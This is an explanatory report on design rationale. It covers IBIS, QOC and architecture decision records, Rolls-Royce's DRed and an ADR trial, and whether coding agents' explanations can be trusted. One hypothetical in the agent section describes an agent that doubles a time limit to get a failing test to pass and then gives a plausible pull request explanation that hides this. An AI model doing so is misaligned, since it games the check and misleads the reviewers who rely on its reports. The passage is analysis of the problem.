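# Design rationale: why engineers rarely record their reasons, and whether AI agents' explanations can be relied on

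## What design rationale is and what a record of it should contain

Design rationale is the reasons behind a design decision. It includes the problem the designers faced, the options they considered, and why they chose one and rejected the rest. Mechanical engineers, civil engineers, interface designers and software developers all use the term. Research on how to record it goes back to 1970, when Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed IBIS, a notation that lays out a discussion as issues, positions and arguments.

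Definitions of design rationale vary. Lee (1997), in *Design rationale systems*, defined it broadly to include the reasons for a decision, its justification, the alternatives, the trade-offs and the argument that led to the outcome. Shipman and McCall (2009), in *Integrating different perspectives on design rationale*, found that people use the term to mean structured argumentation, the documentation that industrial and government projects require, or a design team's ordinary communication, captured for later use.

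All of these differ from documentation of what a team built, such as a drawing that gives a part's dimensions or source code that gives the steps a program carries out. In *Reasoning with Design Rationale*, Burge and Brown argued that rationale is invaluable for revising and maintaining a design because it offers more than a description of the final decisions, which they compared to a snapshot.

The year 2000 bug shows what the snapshot leaves out. *Rationale* (1998), a draft textbook chapter for software engineers, uses it as an example. In the 1960s and 1970s memory was expensive, so programmers stored years as two characters, such as 98 for 1998. They assumed their programs would run for only a few years. The arithmetic works as long as all dates fall in the same century, but in 2001 it gives a person born in 1949 an age of −48. Programmers kept the two-character year even after memory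 prices fell sharply, partly because it had become standard practice and partly because new systems had to work with old ones.

A maintainer who opened such a program in 1995 would have found a two-character field and some subtraction. She could not have learned from them that the price of memory had driven the choice, that the original programmers expected the program to be out of use by then, or which options they had rejected. One of those options, according to the chapter, was a sixteen-bit binary number, which needed too much processing. It would have taken no more room than two eight-bit characters, so a maintainer who guessed that it was rejected to save memory would have been wrong. The finished product doesn't show which options were never built, and a constraint can lapse while the code it shaped stays the same.

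### The components of a full record

In *Decomposing the Rationale of Code Commits* (2019), Al Safwan and Servant asked software developers what a complete record would contain. The answers gave 15 components in four groups. The researchers illustrated them with an imaginary commit, which is a set of changes to a program's files that a developer saves as one unit. The commit lets customers sort a list of products by price, and its developer uses heap sort, one of several standard sorting methods.

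| Group | Component | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Goal | What did you want to achieve? | Sort the product list by price |
| | Need | Why did you need that? | A user asked for it |
| | Benefits | What good does it do? | Many other customers will find it useful |
| Design | Constraints | What limited your choice? | The code must run on devices with little memory |
| | Alternatives | What else could you have done? | Bucket sort, which requires knowing the highest price in advance |
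| | Selected alternative | Why this change and not another? | Heap sort saves memory and has a predictable speed |
| | Dependency | Which other changes does this one rely on? | The source of the product list must switch to a new data format |
| Execution | Committer | Who changed the code? | The developer responsible for the products page |
| | Time | Why at that moment? | A customer contract called for it in release 3.0 |
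| | Location | Which parts changed? | The "product" class |
| | Modifications | What exactly changed there? | A new "sort" method, which the listing code calls first |
| | Explanation of modifications | How does the implementation work? | The steps of the heap sort, one by one |
| Evaluation | Validation | How does the change achieve the goal? | Customers see a sorted list on memory-limited hardware |
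| | Maturity stage | How finished is the code? | A first version that still lacks full tests |
| | Side effects | What else does the change affect? | A test will fail until the data format changes; beginners may find heap sort hard to maintain |

Al Safwan and Servant interviewed 20 developers. They first asked each one to break down the reasons for a commit without help, then showed them a list of nine components from earlier research and invited corrections. The developers proposed 18 additions, and the researchers merged the 27 items into 15. They kept a component even if only one person wanted it. The list is therefore the widest set of things a developer might look for, and they do not recommend filling in all 15 every time.

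Some interviewees wanted a shorter list. Three would have removed alternatives because, as one of them put it, nobody actually implements an alternative. By the usual definition of design rationale they were mistaken, since rejected options are a large part of what readers cannot learn from the finished code. The list also lacks a separate heading for assumptions, which earlier schemes for design rationale had. In the year 2000 case, the most important fact was an assumption about how long the programs would last, and a programmer using these 15 headings would have had to think of putting it under constraints.

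Version control software, which stores successive versions of a program's files, automatically logs who committed a change, where it was made and what was modified. Those three components have the least to do with reasons. People must write most of the others, and the developers in the study reported that alternatives, constraints and the reasons for the selected alternative are among the components they record least often. Yet of the 44 people who took part in the interviews or a follow-up survey, 56% looked for the rationale of a commit several times a week or more, and 47% said that a hard search takes them over half an hour. One interviewee gives up when the system holds no record and the author has left the company. Al Safwan, Elarnaoty and Servant (2022), in *Developers' need for the rationale of code commits*, later studied what makes developers abandon such searches.

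### Justification and decision history

A record with every heading filled in can be either a justification or a decision history. A justification is an argument that a decision is good, whatever led to it. A decision history is an account of what actually led to the decision. Lee's definition includes both, and in everyday use people switch between the two meanings.

Suppose the developer in the sorting example chose heap sort because she already had the code from an earlier project. She noticed only later, while writing up the change, that heap sort suits devices with little memory. If she then writes "I chose heap sort because it saves memory", she gives a sound justification for the choice but misstates why she made it.

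A maintainer who wants to replace the algorithm two years later can usually work from the justification alone, without knowing how the developer arrived at her choice. He needs to find out whether the devices still have little memory and whether the new algorithm would fit, and he can check both against the hardware. The justification would be just as useful to him if someone who had never met the developer had written it.

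After an accident or a security breach, an investigator wants to know whether anybody weighed the risk at the time, what they knew, and whether a deadline settled the matter. She cannot learn this from an argument written afterwards, however good, and it may mislead her by making a hurried decision look considered. The 1998 textbook chapter claims that rationale helps a team tell its carefully evaluated decisions from its rushed ones, but only a decision history can do this.

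Justifications and histories differ even in their individual components. A justification can list any alternative that loses on its merits, including one nobody thought of until after the decision, while a history should list only alternatives that somebody considered beforehand. A reader can test a justification against the product, the requirements and new measurements, but testing a history takes evidence from the time, such as messages, drafts or logs. Maintainers sometimes need the history too, because when the stated argument for a strange piece of code looks weak, it matters whether the author had another reason and never wrote it down.

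### Ways of capturing rationale, and their costs

Lee described five ways of getting rationale into a record. Each has a cost, and the cost falls on different people at different times.

In *reconstruction*, a team keeps a raw record of its work, such as video of its meetings, and somebody later turns it into a structured account. The designers work undisturbed and the writer has time to reflect. But the writing takes longer than many projects can spare, and the writer's bias affects the result. *Rationale* uses the same word for a quicker practice, in which developers recover the reasons for the main decisions while they document the system. This leaves the discarded alternatives and the arguments about them out of the explicit record. More broadly, a reconstructed rationale is any set of reasons that someone writes after the decision from whatever evidence remains.

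*Record-and-replay* captures the discussion as it unfolds, in a video conference, an e-mail thread or a shared database. Designers have to make the record while they are trying to design, and more structure means more interruption, so the format has to stay loose. Gruber and Russell (1993), in *Generative Design Rationale*, doubted that this approach would suffice. They examined the kinds of information that go into explanations of designs, and predicted that structured note-taking tools might prove inadequate. They proposed that software should construct an explanation when an engineer asks for one, using background knowledge and information captured during the design work. Such an explanation is by its nature a justification, and it can serve as a history of the decision only where it draws on the captured information.

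In the *by-product of a method* approach, the team follows a design procedure whose steps produce a record of the rationale, for instance as entries in a fixed schema. Each entry takes little effort, but devising a schema that fits the work is difficult and has to be done first.

The *apprentice* is a program that follows a designer's actions and asks her for an explanation only when a step departs from what its rules predict, so she doesn't have to explain every step. However, someone must first give the program detailed knowledge of the field, or it will ask about everything or about the wrong things.

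*Automatic generation* derives the rationale from a log of the design work or from a formal model of the domain. It takes the designer almost no effort, and the software can regenerate the rationale whenever the design changes. The work comes at the start, in compiling the log and encoding the knowledge.

Later lists add a sixth method, the *historian*, in which a person or a program watches everything the designer does and makes no suggestions. This interrupts nobody, but the watching takes work. Interpretation is a more serious problem, because a log of actions records what the designer did and in what order, and someone still has to infer why.

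Lee complained in 1997 that most systems for design rationale ignored practical matters such as cost-effective use. Language models have since changed how much work several of these methods take. A model can write a reconstructed rationale in seconds, without anyone encoding knowledge of the domain beforehand, and the software around it can log each step as it happens.

### Coding agents and the explanations they write

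A developer who commits a change attaches a *commit message*, a short note about it. In many projects, the developer then opens a *pull request*, a proposed code change with a description, which colleagues review before merging it into the main program. Bug reports and feature requests are kept in a separate list of issues, each with its own discussion.

The reasons for one change can be scattered across all of these. Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, give an example from OkHttp, a Java library for making web requests. A commit removed the library's support for ALPN, a mechanism by which a program tells a server which protocols it can use. The commit message, "Dropping ALPN support", gave only the goal. The need for the change was recorded in a code comment about a bug in Android 4.4 and in two issue reports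 about a function that was unsafe for simultaneous use and could crash the program. One of those reports also described the alternatives, which were small workarounds to use until a permanent fix in Android became widely available. A developer who read only the commit message would not have known that the problem was temporary.

A *coding agent* is a language model that reads, edits and runs code over many steps with little supervision. A person may ask it to fix a fault and come back to a finished pull request. The *trajectory* is the log of the agent's messages, tool calls (actions such as opening a file or running the tests) and their results. The *chain of thought* is the text the model writes while working towards an answer or action. When the agent also writes the commit message and the pull request description, reviewers get an explanation that took no human effort to write.

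Some of these texts are stronger evidence than others. An accurate log of a tool call and its result establishes what happened, for example that the agent ran the tests at a certain point and two of them failed. The chain of thought and the pull request description contain claims about reasons, which can be wrong. The chain of thought comes before the action and so could have influenced it, but a description written at the end of the session is a reconstruction, even if only a minute has passed.

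An explanation is *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing, and *faithful* if it names the considerations that drove the choice. For example, an agent that must get a failing test to pass might succeed by doubling a time limit, then write in the pull request description that the longer limit helps users on slow connections. The reviewer finds this plausible, and it may even be true. If the failing test alone drove the change, the explanation is still unfaithful. The omission matters because a reviewer who knew about the test would have asked why the program had become slow.

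A decision history is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it gives the reasons that actually led to the decision. A justification doesn't have to be faithful, as long as its premises are true and support the decision. Plausibility is the easiest property for a busy reviewer to judge, but a plausible explanation may be unfaithful, and its premises may be false or fail to support the decision.

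This report addresses two questions. The first is why the developers whom Al Safwan and Servant studied seldom write down the alternatives and constraints that they later search for, even though 70% of them said they record rationale often or almost always. The second is whether the rationale that AI agents produce with almost no effort is reliable, and whether a reviewer can use it as a justification, a decision history, or neither.

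## How IBIS, QOC and architecture decision records work

Engineers have had a notation for recording alternatives and constraints since IBIS appeared in 1970. QOC followed in 1989, and the architecture decision record (ADR) in 2011. The three require different things from the writer, and working an invented decision through each makes the differences easier to see.

Ana, Ben and Chloe run a website that dental clinics use to manage appointments. A web server handles each browser request separately, so after a receptionist logs in, the server needs a way to recognise her next request. It uses a *session*, a small record of who she is and how long her login lasts. The team must choose between three places to keep the sessions.

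- A *signed cookie* keeps the session in the browser. A cookie is a short text that the browser stores and sends back with every request. The server writes the session into it and adds a signature, which it computes with a secret key, so that it can detect tampering.
- A *database table* keeps the session on the company's side. The cookie then holds only a long random number, and the server looks that number up in the table.
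- An *in-memory cache* works like the table, except that a separate program holds the sessions in memory. Reading them is faster, but a restart of that program wipes them out.

### IBIS: issues, positions and arguments

IBIS has three basic elements. An *issue* is a question that people deliberate, a *position* is a proposed answer, and an *argument* is a reason for or against a position. The *resolution* of an issue is the decision about which positions to accept and which to reject. Suppose the team meets for half an hour and Chloe takes notes in this form:

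- Issue 1: Where should the site keep login sessions?
  - Position 1a: In a signed cookie.
    - For: The servers need no lookup. (Ana)
    - Against: If a thief takes a laptop, nobody can end its session before the cookie expires. (Ben)
  - Position 1b: In a database table.
    - For: Deleting one row ends a session at once. (Ben)
    - Against: Every request costs an extra database query. (Chloe)
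  - Position 1c: In an in-memory cache.
    - For: The database does no extra work. (Chloe)
    - Against: The team would have to run another service. (Ben)
- Issue 2: How soon after a clinic reports a theft must the session end?
  - Position 2a: When the cookie expires, at the end of the working day.
    - For: Thefts are rare. (Ana)
  - Position 2b: Within a minute.
    - For: The contract with the clinics requires it. (Chloe)

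Ben argued against the signed cookie because it stays valid until it expires. Ana accepted this but doubted that it mattered much. They were now disagreeing about a different question, so Chloe recorded it as Issue 2 and linked it to Ben's argument. The team accepted position 2b because of the contract, and that ruled out the signed cookie.

The remaining options were the table and the cache, and Chloe was still worried about the extra query. Whether the database can take the load is a question of fact. *Issues as Elements of Information Systems* (Kunz and Rittel, 1970) puts such questions in a separate category from issues, according to the abstract reproduced in CogNexus Institute's *Horst Rittel's Legacy*. Ben checked during the meeting and found that the site receives 200 requests a second at its busiest, and that the database answers this kind of query in about a millisecond. The team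 then chose the table.

Each of the three positions on issue 1 has one argument for it and one against, and the basic notation has no weights, so the team could not choose by counting arguments. The notation also has no required place for the reason behind a resolution, so a reader of Chloe's notes can see that the team picked the table but has to work out that the contract eliminated the cookie and that Ben's figures dealt with the objection about load.

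### Why IBIS looks the way it does

Kunz and Rittel meant IBIS to support the planning of political decisions, which involves much larger disagreements. Government agencies were already trying out three paper versions when Kunz and Rittel wrote. Three years later, Rittel and Webber (1973) argued in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* that problems of public policy have no definitive and objective answers, partly because a society with many competing interests has no undisputed public good. They called such problems "wicked" and the ones that science handles well "tame".

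A town that is planning a bypass has a wicked problem. Residents want less traffic and shopkeepers want passing customers, so they disagree about what the road is for even before they discuss its route. No measurement will settle that dispute. *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (Fischer, Lemke and colleagues, 1991) explains that Rittel held that somebody eventually has to settle such a dispute by a partly political judgement. IBIS was supposed to help people reason better before making that judgement. It therefore allows any position someone wants to defend, and it doesn't require participants to agree on goals beforehand.

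The login decision is a tame problem by comparison. The contract answered its hardest question, and the town has no contract to consult.

### PHI and the links between issues

Public bodies ran a series of IBIS projects during the 1970s, but none got past the pilot stage. Raymond McCall, who co-wrote *Making Argumentation Serve Design*, concluded that the notation was partly to blame because it left out two kinds of information.

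The first was dependency between answers. The original IBIS had links between issues, such as "more general than", "similar to", "replaces", "temporal successor of" and "logical successor of". Chloe could mark issue 2 as a logical successor of issue 1. A reader would then know that the second question followed from the first, but no link would show that the answer to issue 2 rules out one of the answers to issue 1.

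McCall's other complaint was that IBIS in practice favoured questions likely to cause controversy over those nobody debates, although Kunz and Rittel did have a category for questions of fact. For example, the site has two web servers, but this does not appear in the notes because nobody at the meeting argued about it. The number shaped the decision because a receptionist's next click may reach either server. Neither server can simply keep sessions in its own memory, so an in-memory cache has to be a separate service that both can reach. Ben's only objection to the cache was that the team would have to run another service, and a reader who doesn't know about the second server can't tell why the cache has to be a separate service.

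McCall's revised method, the Procedural Hierarchy of Issues (PHI), counts every design question as an issue, whether or not anyone deliberates it. It also replaces the old assortment of links with a single relation, in which one issue *serves* another when the answer to the first affects the answer to the second. The most common case is the *subissue*. A is a subissue of B if and only if A serves B and somebody raised B first. In the example, issue 2 is a subissue of issue 1. If the team had fixed the one-minute limit the previous year, while negotiating with the clinics, that issue would serve issue 1 without being a subissue of it.

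A PHI map starts from one root issue that represents the whole project. Fischer and colleagues mapped a kitchen design in both IBIS and PHI. In the IBIS version, questions about the walls, the sink and the stove form a tangled network, linked mostly by "similar to" and "temporal successor of". The PHI version starts with the question of what the kitchen's design should be, divides it into which components the kitchen needs and where they should go, and continues down to individual items. It also includes the size of the family, which nobody would debate but which affects what equipment the kitchen needs.

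The result is nearly a tree, but some issues have more than one parent. The one-minute limit might serve a question about password resets as well as the one about sessions. If the clinics agree to relax the limit, a maintainer can start from that issue and follow the serve links up to every decision she should reconsider. She could not do this with Chloe's original notes unless she already knew where to look.

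### IBIS on a computer

Maps of this kind are laborious to keep on paper. In 1979 McCall's group in Heidelberg tried to maintain PHI records with typewriters and word processors, but this took so much work and led to so many errors that by 1980 they had decided to write software. Their program, MIKROPLIS, was the first issue-based *hypertext* system, in which users could follow links from one item to another.

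Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman brought the idea to software engineers in the late 1980s with gIBIS (graphical IBIS), which draws issues, positions and arguments as labelled nodes on a screen. A position "responds to" an issue, and an argument "supports" or "objects to" a position. An issue can also question an argument, which is how a gIBIS user would record Ana's doubt that theft was common enough to matter.

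Compendium is a descendant of gIBIS. Al Selvin and Maarten Sierhuis began it in the mid-1990s at the telephone company NYNEX. It adds node types for decisions, notes and references, and it lets the same node appear in several maps, so the contract clause could be in both the session map and the password map. Groups often use it for *dialogue mapping*, in which a facilitator projects the map during a meeting, enters what people say as issues, ideas and arguments, and checks with them that she has understood.

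Slack, Bachler and colleagues (2006) claimed that professionals in diverse settings had used software like this to show that capturing argument maps was practical and useful. They were describing their own approach, in which skilled facilitators play a large part. Industrial trials are a better guide to whether a team without a facilitator would maintain such maps.

### QOC: questions, options and criteria

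Allan MacLean, Richard Young and Thomas Moran, who worked on user interfaces, introduced QOC in 1989 and published a fuller account with Victoria Bellotti in 1991. In QOC, a *question* identifies a key issue in the design, an *option* is a possible answer, and a *criterion* is a basis for preferring one option to another. *Assessments* link options to criteria. In a QOC diagram, a solid line means the option does well on the criterion, and a dashed line means it does badly.

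The day after the meeting, Ben writes up the decision about login sessions this way. The question is where the site should keep them. A plus stands for a solid line and a minus for a dashed one.

| Criterion | Signed cookie | Database table | In-memory cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team can end a session within a minute | − | + | + |
| The database does no extra work | + | − | + |
| A restart logs nobody out | + | + | − |
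| The team runs no additional service | + | + | − |

Six of these twelve assessments repeat arguments from the meeting. Nobody had mentioned the other six, one of which was that restarting the cache would log out every receptionist in every clinic. Nothing in the IBIS notes showed that anything was missing, because a discussion can end without anyone having compared all the options on the same grounds. A missing line in a QOC diagram is easy to see, and Ben thought of the third criterion while trying to fill in the column for the cache.

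When Issue 2 became the first criterion, he also lost the record of Ana's view that thefts are too rare to matter, and of the contract that overruled it. A later reader sees a one-minute limit and can't tell that anyone questioned it. She may also count three pluses each for the cookie and the table and call it a draw, although the contract makes the first criterion compulsory and the others are only preferences. Ben can draw a box around the table to show that it was chosen, but he has to add a note to explain why it beat the cookie.

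The signs are also relative. *Design Space Analysis*, Naver Labs Europe's description of the project QOC belongs to, defines the lines as relatively positive or relatively negative. The minus under the database table means that this option would put more load on the database than the other two. The diagram also cannot show that the database would handle this load, 200 short queries a second, easily.

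An option can lead to further questions. If the team keeps sessions in a table, how should it delete the expired ones? A nightly job would be simple, while deleting each expired row when a server comes across it would leave behind the sessions of people who never return. These options get their own criteria and assessments, and the diagram grows from the choices the team has made.

### A space of designs

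MacLean and his colleagues wanted design to produce a *design space*, meaning the product and its alternatives, together with the reasons for choosing among them. They argued that it is easier to understand why a product is the way it is when you can see how it might have been different.

The 1991 paper compared QOC with IBIS. According to AcaWiki's summary of it, *Questions, Options, and Criteria*, the paper treated a QOC diagram as a condensation of a history recorded in IBIS. An IBIS issue can be about anything that comes up, while a QOC question exists to organise the options. IBIS arguments record what people say as they say it, so they may be less coherent and succinct than QOC criteria, which can be added later, after some thought. A team could therefore use IBIS in the meeting and QOC the next day, as Chloe and Ben did.

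In this reference's terms, a QOC diagram is a justification. It sets out why the database table is a good choice, and Ben could include a criterion that played no part in the meeting. An IBIS map made during the discussion is closer to a decision history, but it records only what people were willing to say aloud. If Ana preferred cookies because she had built a cookie system in her last job but didn't say so, the map would still list the absence of a lookup as her reason.

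Teaching material sometimes overlooks the difference. The University of Cape Town's *MSc-IT Study Material* states that if a better solution turns up later, a design rationale makes it obvious whether the designers had considered and discarded it or had never thought of it. This is true if the writer entered only options considered before the decision, but QOC doesn't require that. Suppose Ben adds a fourth column a week later for a commercial login service he has just read about, with a plus or a minus on each criterion. Someone reading it two years later would conclude that the team had considered and rejected the service.

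The diagram is most useful when designers reuse it. The same course material suggests that they can carry a rationale over unchanged if the context of use is the same, and can otherwise use the old decisions to inform new ones. Suppose the team builds a second site where patients read dental care advice. A stolen session does little harm there and no contract applies, so the first criterion no longer matters. The signed cookie has a plus on all three remaining criteria, and the team can reach a different answer in a few minutes without repeating the analysis.

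Other notations break arguments down in more detail. Stephen Toulmin's 1958 model, which predates IBIS, splits an argument into a claim, the data that support it, the warrant that connects the two, the backing for the warrant, a qualifier such as "probably", and possible rebuttals. Jintae Lee's Decision Representation Language (DRL), from 1991, treats each statement that an alternative achieves a goal as a claim that people can support or dispute. Either would let Ben attach his traffic figures to the minus under the database table, but he would have to write more.

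### Architecture decision records

An architecture decision record (ADR) is a short text file about one decision. Michael Nygard proposed the format in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), an article written in that format. According to *Architecture Decision Record*, a guide on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, Nygard coined the name but did not invent the decision log.

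Nygard considered a developer who joins a project and finds a puzzling decision. Without knowing the reasons for it, she can only accept or change it blindly. If she accepts it and circumstances have changed, the project keeps a decision it should revisit, and after enough of these the team becomes afraid to change anything. If she changes it, she may break a requirement that no test covers. Nygard thought long specifications did not help because, in his experience, teams never keep them up to date and nobody reads them.

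He therefore kept the format small and limited it to "architecturally significant" decisions. These are decisions that affect a system's structure, its interfaces, its dependencies, the techniques used to build it, or its *non-functional characteristics*, which are qualities such as speed and security. The choice of session storage qualifies because it affects security and could add a dependency on a cache. The wording of the login button does not. Ana writes the record:

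> **ADR 7: Login sessions in the database**
>
> *Context:* The site runs on two web servers and one database. Receptionists work on laptops, which are occasionally stolen. Our contract requires us to end the session on a stolen laptop within a minute of the clinic's call. A signed cookie stays valid until it expires. The site receives up to 200 requests a second.
>
> *Decision:* We will keep each session as a row in the database and give the browser only a random number that identifies it.
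>
> *Status:* Accepted.
>
> *Consequences:* Support staff can end a session by deleting one row. Receptionists stay logged in when we restart a web server. Every request needs one more database query, so a slow database will slow down every page. We need a nightly job to delete expired rows.

In Nygard's format, the title is a short noun phrase. The context states the facts in neutral language, including those that favor different choices, and the decision is a full sentence that begins "We will". The status is "proposed" until the project's stakeholders agree, and "accepted" once they do. The consequences must include the unwelcome ones. Nygard wanted the whole document to take one or two pages and read like a conversation with a future developer, and he warned against using bullet points as an excuse not to write complete sentences.

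The file goes into the project's repository, next to the code, so developers can find it with the tools they already use. Version control also records when Ana added it.

The context section partly serves the same purpose as McCall's undebated issues. Ana mentions the two web servers there to describe the situation, and she can do so even if nobody argued about them. But she mentions the cookie only in passing and the cache not at all. None of Nygard's five parts is for rejected options, so Ana has followed the format correctly and still left out the team's second choice. The developers whom Al Safwan and Servant interviewed named alternatives among the components they record least often, and this form of ADR has no section that would prompt them to include any.

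Nygard acknowledged that his evidence for the format was slight. His firm's projects had used it for about three months. Six to ten developers had rotated through those projects, and all of them said they appreciated the context the records gave.

### Reversing a decision

Two years later, the site's peak traffic has grown to 6,000 requests a second. The team already runs an in-memory cache for search results, so one of the old objections to using one no longer applies. Ana and her colleagues decide to move the sessions into that cache.

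Under Nygard's rules, the team writes ADR 31, "Login sessions in the shared cache", and changes the status of ADR 7 to "Superseded by ADR 31", but leaves the rest of ADR 7 as it is. The team numbers records in sequence and never reuses a number, so a reference to ADR 7 in an old code comment still leads to the right file. The consequences of one record also tend to become the context of a later one. ADR 7 listed a database query for every request among its consequences, and ADR 31 opens with the trouble those queries now cause.

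Nygard kept the old record because it is still useful to know what the decision used to be. If Ana had rewritten ADR 7 to describe the cache, version control would still hold the earlier text, but a reader would have to suspect it existed and look for it. With two files, Ana can see at once that the database was a reasonable choice at 200 requests a second. She can also see that the contract still applies, so she won't propose signed cookies.

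The rule only works when somebody makes a new decision. If the clinics drop the one-minute limit and nobody on the team thinks of the sessions, ADR 7 stays "accepted" even though its context section is out of date. Nygard expected changes in a project's context to make it clear when to revisit an old decision, which seems optimistic. Programmers adopted the two-character year because memory was expensive, and they kept using it after prices fell. A written record of the old prices would have helped only those who thought to compare them with the current ones.

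### MADR

Later templates restore the rejected options. The best known is MADR, short for Markdown Architectural Decision Records (Markdown is a simple way of formatting plain text). It has a section for the context and the problem, an optional one for "decision drivers", a list of considered options, and an outcome that names the chosen option and continues with "because". A further optional section gives the pros and cons of every option. Each entry there begins "Good, because", "Neutral, because" or "Bad, because". For the cache, Ana could write:

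> *In-memory cache*
>
> Good, because the database does no extra work.
>
> Good, because we can end a session at once.
>
> Bad, because we would have to run another service.
>
> Bad, because a restart would log out every receptionist.

This is close to QOC in prose. The decision drivers correspond to criteria, and the "because" after the chosen option is where the writer gives the reason that both Chloe's notes and Ben's diagram lacked. Unlike QOC's grid, MADR lists pros and cons separately for each option and doesn't require the writer to judge every option on the same points, so Ana could mention restarts under the cache and forget them under the cookie, much as the team did in its meeting. A writer in a hurry can also skip the optional sections, but the list of considered options remains, so a reader still learns that the team knew about the cache.

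### The three methods compared

| | IBIS | QOC | ADR, in Nygard's format |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer has to state | The question, the proposed answers, and which answer each argument supports or opposes | The criteria, and how each option does on them | The facts of the situation, the decision, and its good and bad consequences |
| The writer can leave out | Why one argument outweighed another; questions nobody debated | Who disagreed; how much each criterion counted; what happened when | The rejected options and the arguments for them |
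| Effort for the login decision | Sorting remarks into types throughout a meeting | Finding four criteria and making twelve assessments | One page, by one person, after the decision |
| A reader can look up | Everything people said about a given answer | Which options fail a given criterion | Which decisions are in force, and what replaced the others |

A careful QOC analysis assesses every option against every criterion, so a question with three options and four criteria takes twelve judgements, and one with eight options and ten criteria takes eighty. But an ADR stays at about a page however long the team argued, and *Architecture Decision Record* advises writers to link to supporting material instead of including it.

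The size of an IBIS or PHI map depends on how much people have to say. In 1984 an American physician hired by McCall's group to test MIKROPLIS spent 11 weeks on a map of health care policy that came to 500 single-spaced pages. He believed that no other method would have got him so far. But he had been hired to produce the map. Fischer and colleagues found that people who had something else to design were less willing to make one, because the software did only the clerical work and they still had to do the thinking and editing.

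How useful each kind of record is depends on the reader's question. A new developer who asks why the site doesn't use signed cookies will find the answer in any of the three, and fastest in the ADR, which she can read in a minute. If she asks what else the team must reconsider when the contract changes, a PHI map already contains the links she needs. A team that keeps ADRs would have to search all its files for the word "contract", and would miss any relevant record that didn't use it. QOC diagrams would answer her question if the team had phrased the one-minute limit the same way each time.

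An investigator needs to know whether anyone foresaw a problem before the team decided. Suppose that in the first winter a badly written monthly report overloads the database, and every page of the site stalls because each request now waits for a session lookup. In the ADR she finds the sentence about a slow database, and version control shows that Ana had written it by a certain date. She can't tell from this whether the team discussed the risk or Ana thought of it while filling in the consequences. Ben's diagram has a minus in the right place, but he could have added it at any time. Chloe's notes contain an objection about extra queries under her own name, which is the best evidence of the three that somebody raised the matter in time. It is good evidence only because she took the notes during the meeting, and the investigator couldn't tell from the notes alone if Chloe had instead written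 them from memory a week later.

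## Field trials and practitioners' accounts of why recording stops

Few real teams record their reasons as diligently as Ana, Ben and Chloe, who wrote up one decision three times. In *Design Rationale* (2006), Horner and Atwood asked why there are so many more papers about systems for recording rationale than about successes with them. There are few published trials with working engineers, and the people who reported them had usually built or introduced the tool, so they had a stake in the result.

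In an early trial, a development project at NCR, an American maker of cash registers and computers, used IBIS. Yakemovic and Conklin (1990) described it in *Report on a Development Project Use of an Issue-Based Information System*, and researchers who cited them soon afterwards remarked that few successes had been recorded. The pair followed with *A Process-Oriented Approach to Design Rationale* (1991), and Horner and Atwood cite them for the view that designers should concentrate on solving problems rather than on capturing their decisions. Conklin had helped create gIBIS, so he had reason to want designers to capture more. If they were right, a method lasts only where recording is part of solving the problem.

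### DRed at Rolls-Royce

Rolls-Royce, which makes aircraft engines, is the strongest candidate for a company where engineers kept recording their reasons. Rob Bracewell of the University of Cambridge developed the Design Rationale editor (DRed), a program descended from IBIS, and tested it at Rolls-Royce. DRed lets engineers link one chart to another when their reasoning no longer fits on the screen.

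In 2004 Bracewell, Ahmed and Wallace wrote in *DRed and Design Folders* that practising designers appeared "surprisingly willing" to use the DRed software, unlike other tools of its type. That year Rolls-Royce gave DRed an award for creativity, and the University of Cambridge announced that the company was rapidly adopting it. In 2007 Bracewell, Gourtovaia and colleagues reported in *Extending design rationale to capture an integrated design information space* that DRed had gradually come into widespread use in an international aerospace company, although it was still essentially a research prototype. According to Eureka magazine's *Colouring the path to design success*, Rolls-Royce rolled it out to 600 designers in Derby, Bristol, Dahlewitz and Montreal and made it mandatory for all design reviews. Each designer took a two-and-a-half-hour training course.

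What the engineers used DRed for probably explains much of this. They used it mainly in early design and to diagnose problems in products already in service. An engineer investigating a cracked part has to list the possible causes and weigh the evidence for each. A DRed chart is a convenient place to do that, and she would want something like it even if nobody opened the file again.

The rule about design reviews gave her another reason. She had to show the chart to colleagues during the project, so she didn't have to trust that a future maintainer would want it. She also had help that most engineers lack. Three people inside Rolls-Royce had taken on introducing the software, and they shared the award with Bracewell and his Cambridge colleague Ken Wallace.

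So engineers will keep using an IBIS-style notation under some conditions, but it is harder to say whether they would choose to. The early remark about willing designers and the gradual spread both suggest that some of the use was voluntary, though a compulsory tool will be widely used whatever its users think of it. The people who reported on the tool were also close to the project. Bracewell and Wallace wrote *Capturing design rationale* (2009), which called DRed simple and unobtrusive, with Moss and another of the three people who had introduced it at Rolls-Royce.

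A rule can ensure that an engineer has a chart at the review, but not that she drew it while she was deciding. If she drew it the evening before the review, it only justifies a decision she had already made, though that may be all the reviewers need.

### ADRs at a Swedish consultancy

The trial of ADRs was smaller, and the researchers described it in more detail. The first account, *Exploring the Adoption and Effectiveness of Architecture Decision Records* (Ahmeti, Linder and Wohlrab, 2023), gives the period of use as two months. The full account, *Architecture Decision Records in Practice* (Ahmeti, Linder and colleagues, 2024), describes a three-month study. The team used *action research*, in which researchers help an organisation change something and study the results.

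The company was a Swedish engineering and consulting firm. Two teams took part, one of eight people and one of six. They maintained a system used by the firm's 19,000 employees and built from *microservices*, small programs that run separately and work together. The teams had a wiki and a regular forum where developers presented their decisions, but no fixed way of writing decisions down. Five of the six people who answered a first survey said that colleagues documented architectural decisions only rarely or occasionally. The system's history was largely unwritten, and each new colleague had to learn it from the others in meetings.

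The researchers held a workshop and proposed a template based on Nygard's. The participants asked for two more sections, one for tags and one for the options they had considered and the reasons for discarding them. The second request addresses the same gap as MADR, which the participants had noticed for themselves. The researchers also gave them a sample record about the decision to adopt ADRs, but in the simplified version the researchers published, the section for considered options is blank. The teams agreed on seven guidelines, including that a second developer would review each record before publication and that commit messages would refer to the relevant records.

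In a second survey, eight of nine participants said they were satisfied with how they documented decisions, compared with three of six at the start, and seven of the nine had used the documentation. One team made ADRs part of its daily meetings. An architect found them easy to write, and a developer was glad that he no longer needed to remember what he had written down.

One architect said the hardest part was deciding whether a change deserved a record or was just ordinary maintenance. Choosing where to put a record was also difficult. Developers wanted to keep it next to the code it concerned, but a decision about one service could affect another team's service without the decision's author knowing, and that team would never look in the author's repository. Some developers found it difficult to fit the writing into their working day.

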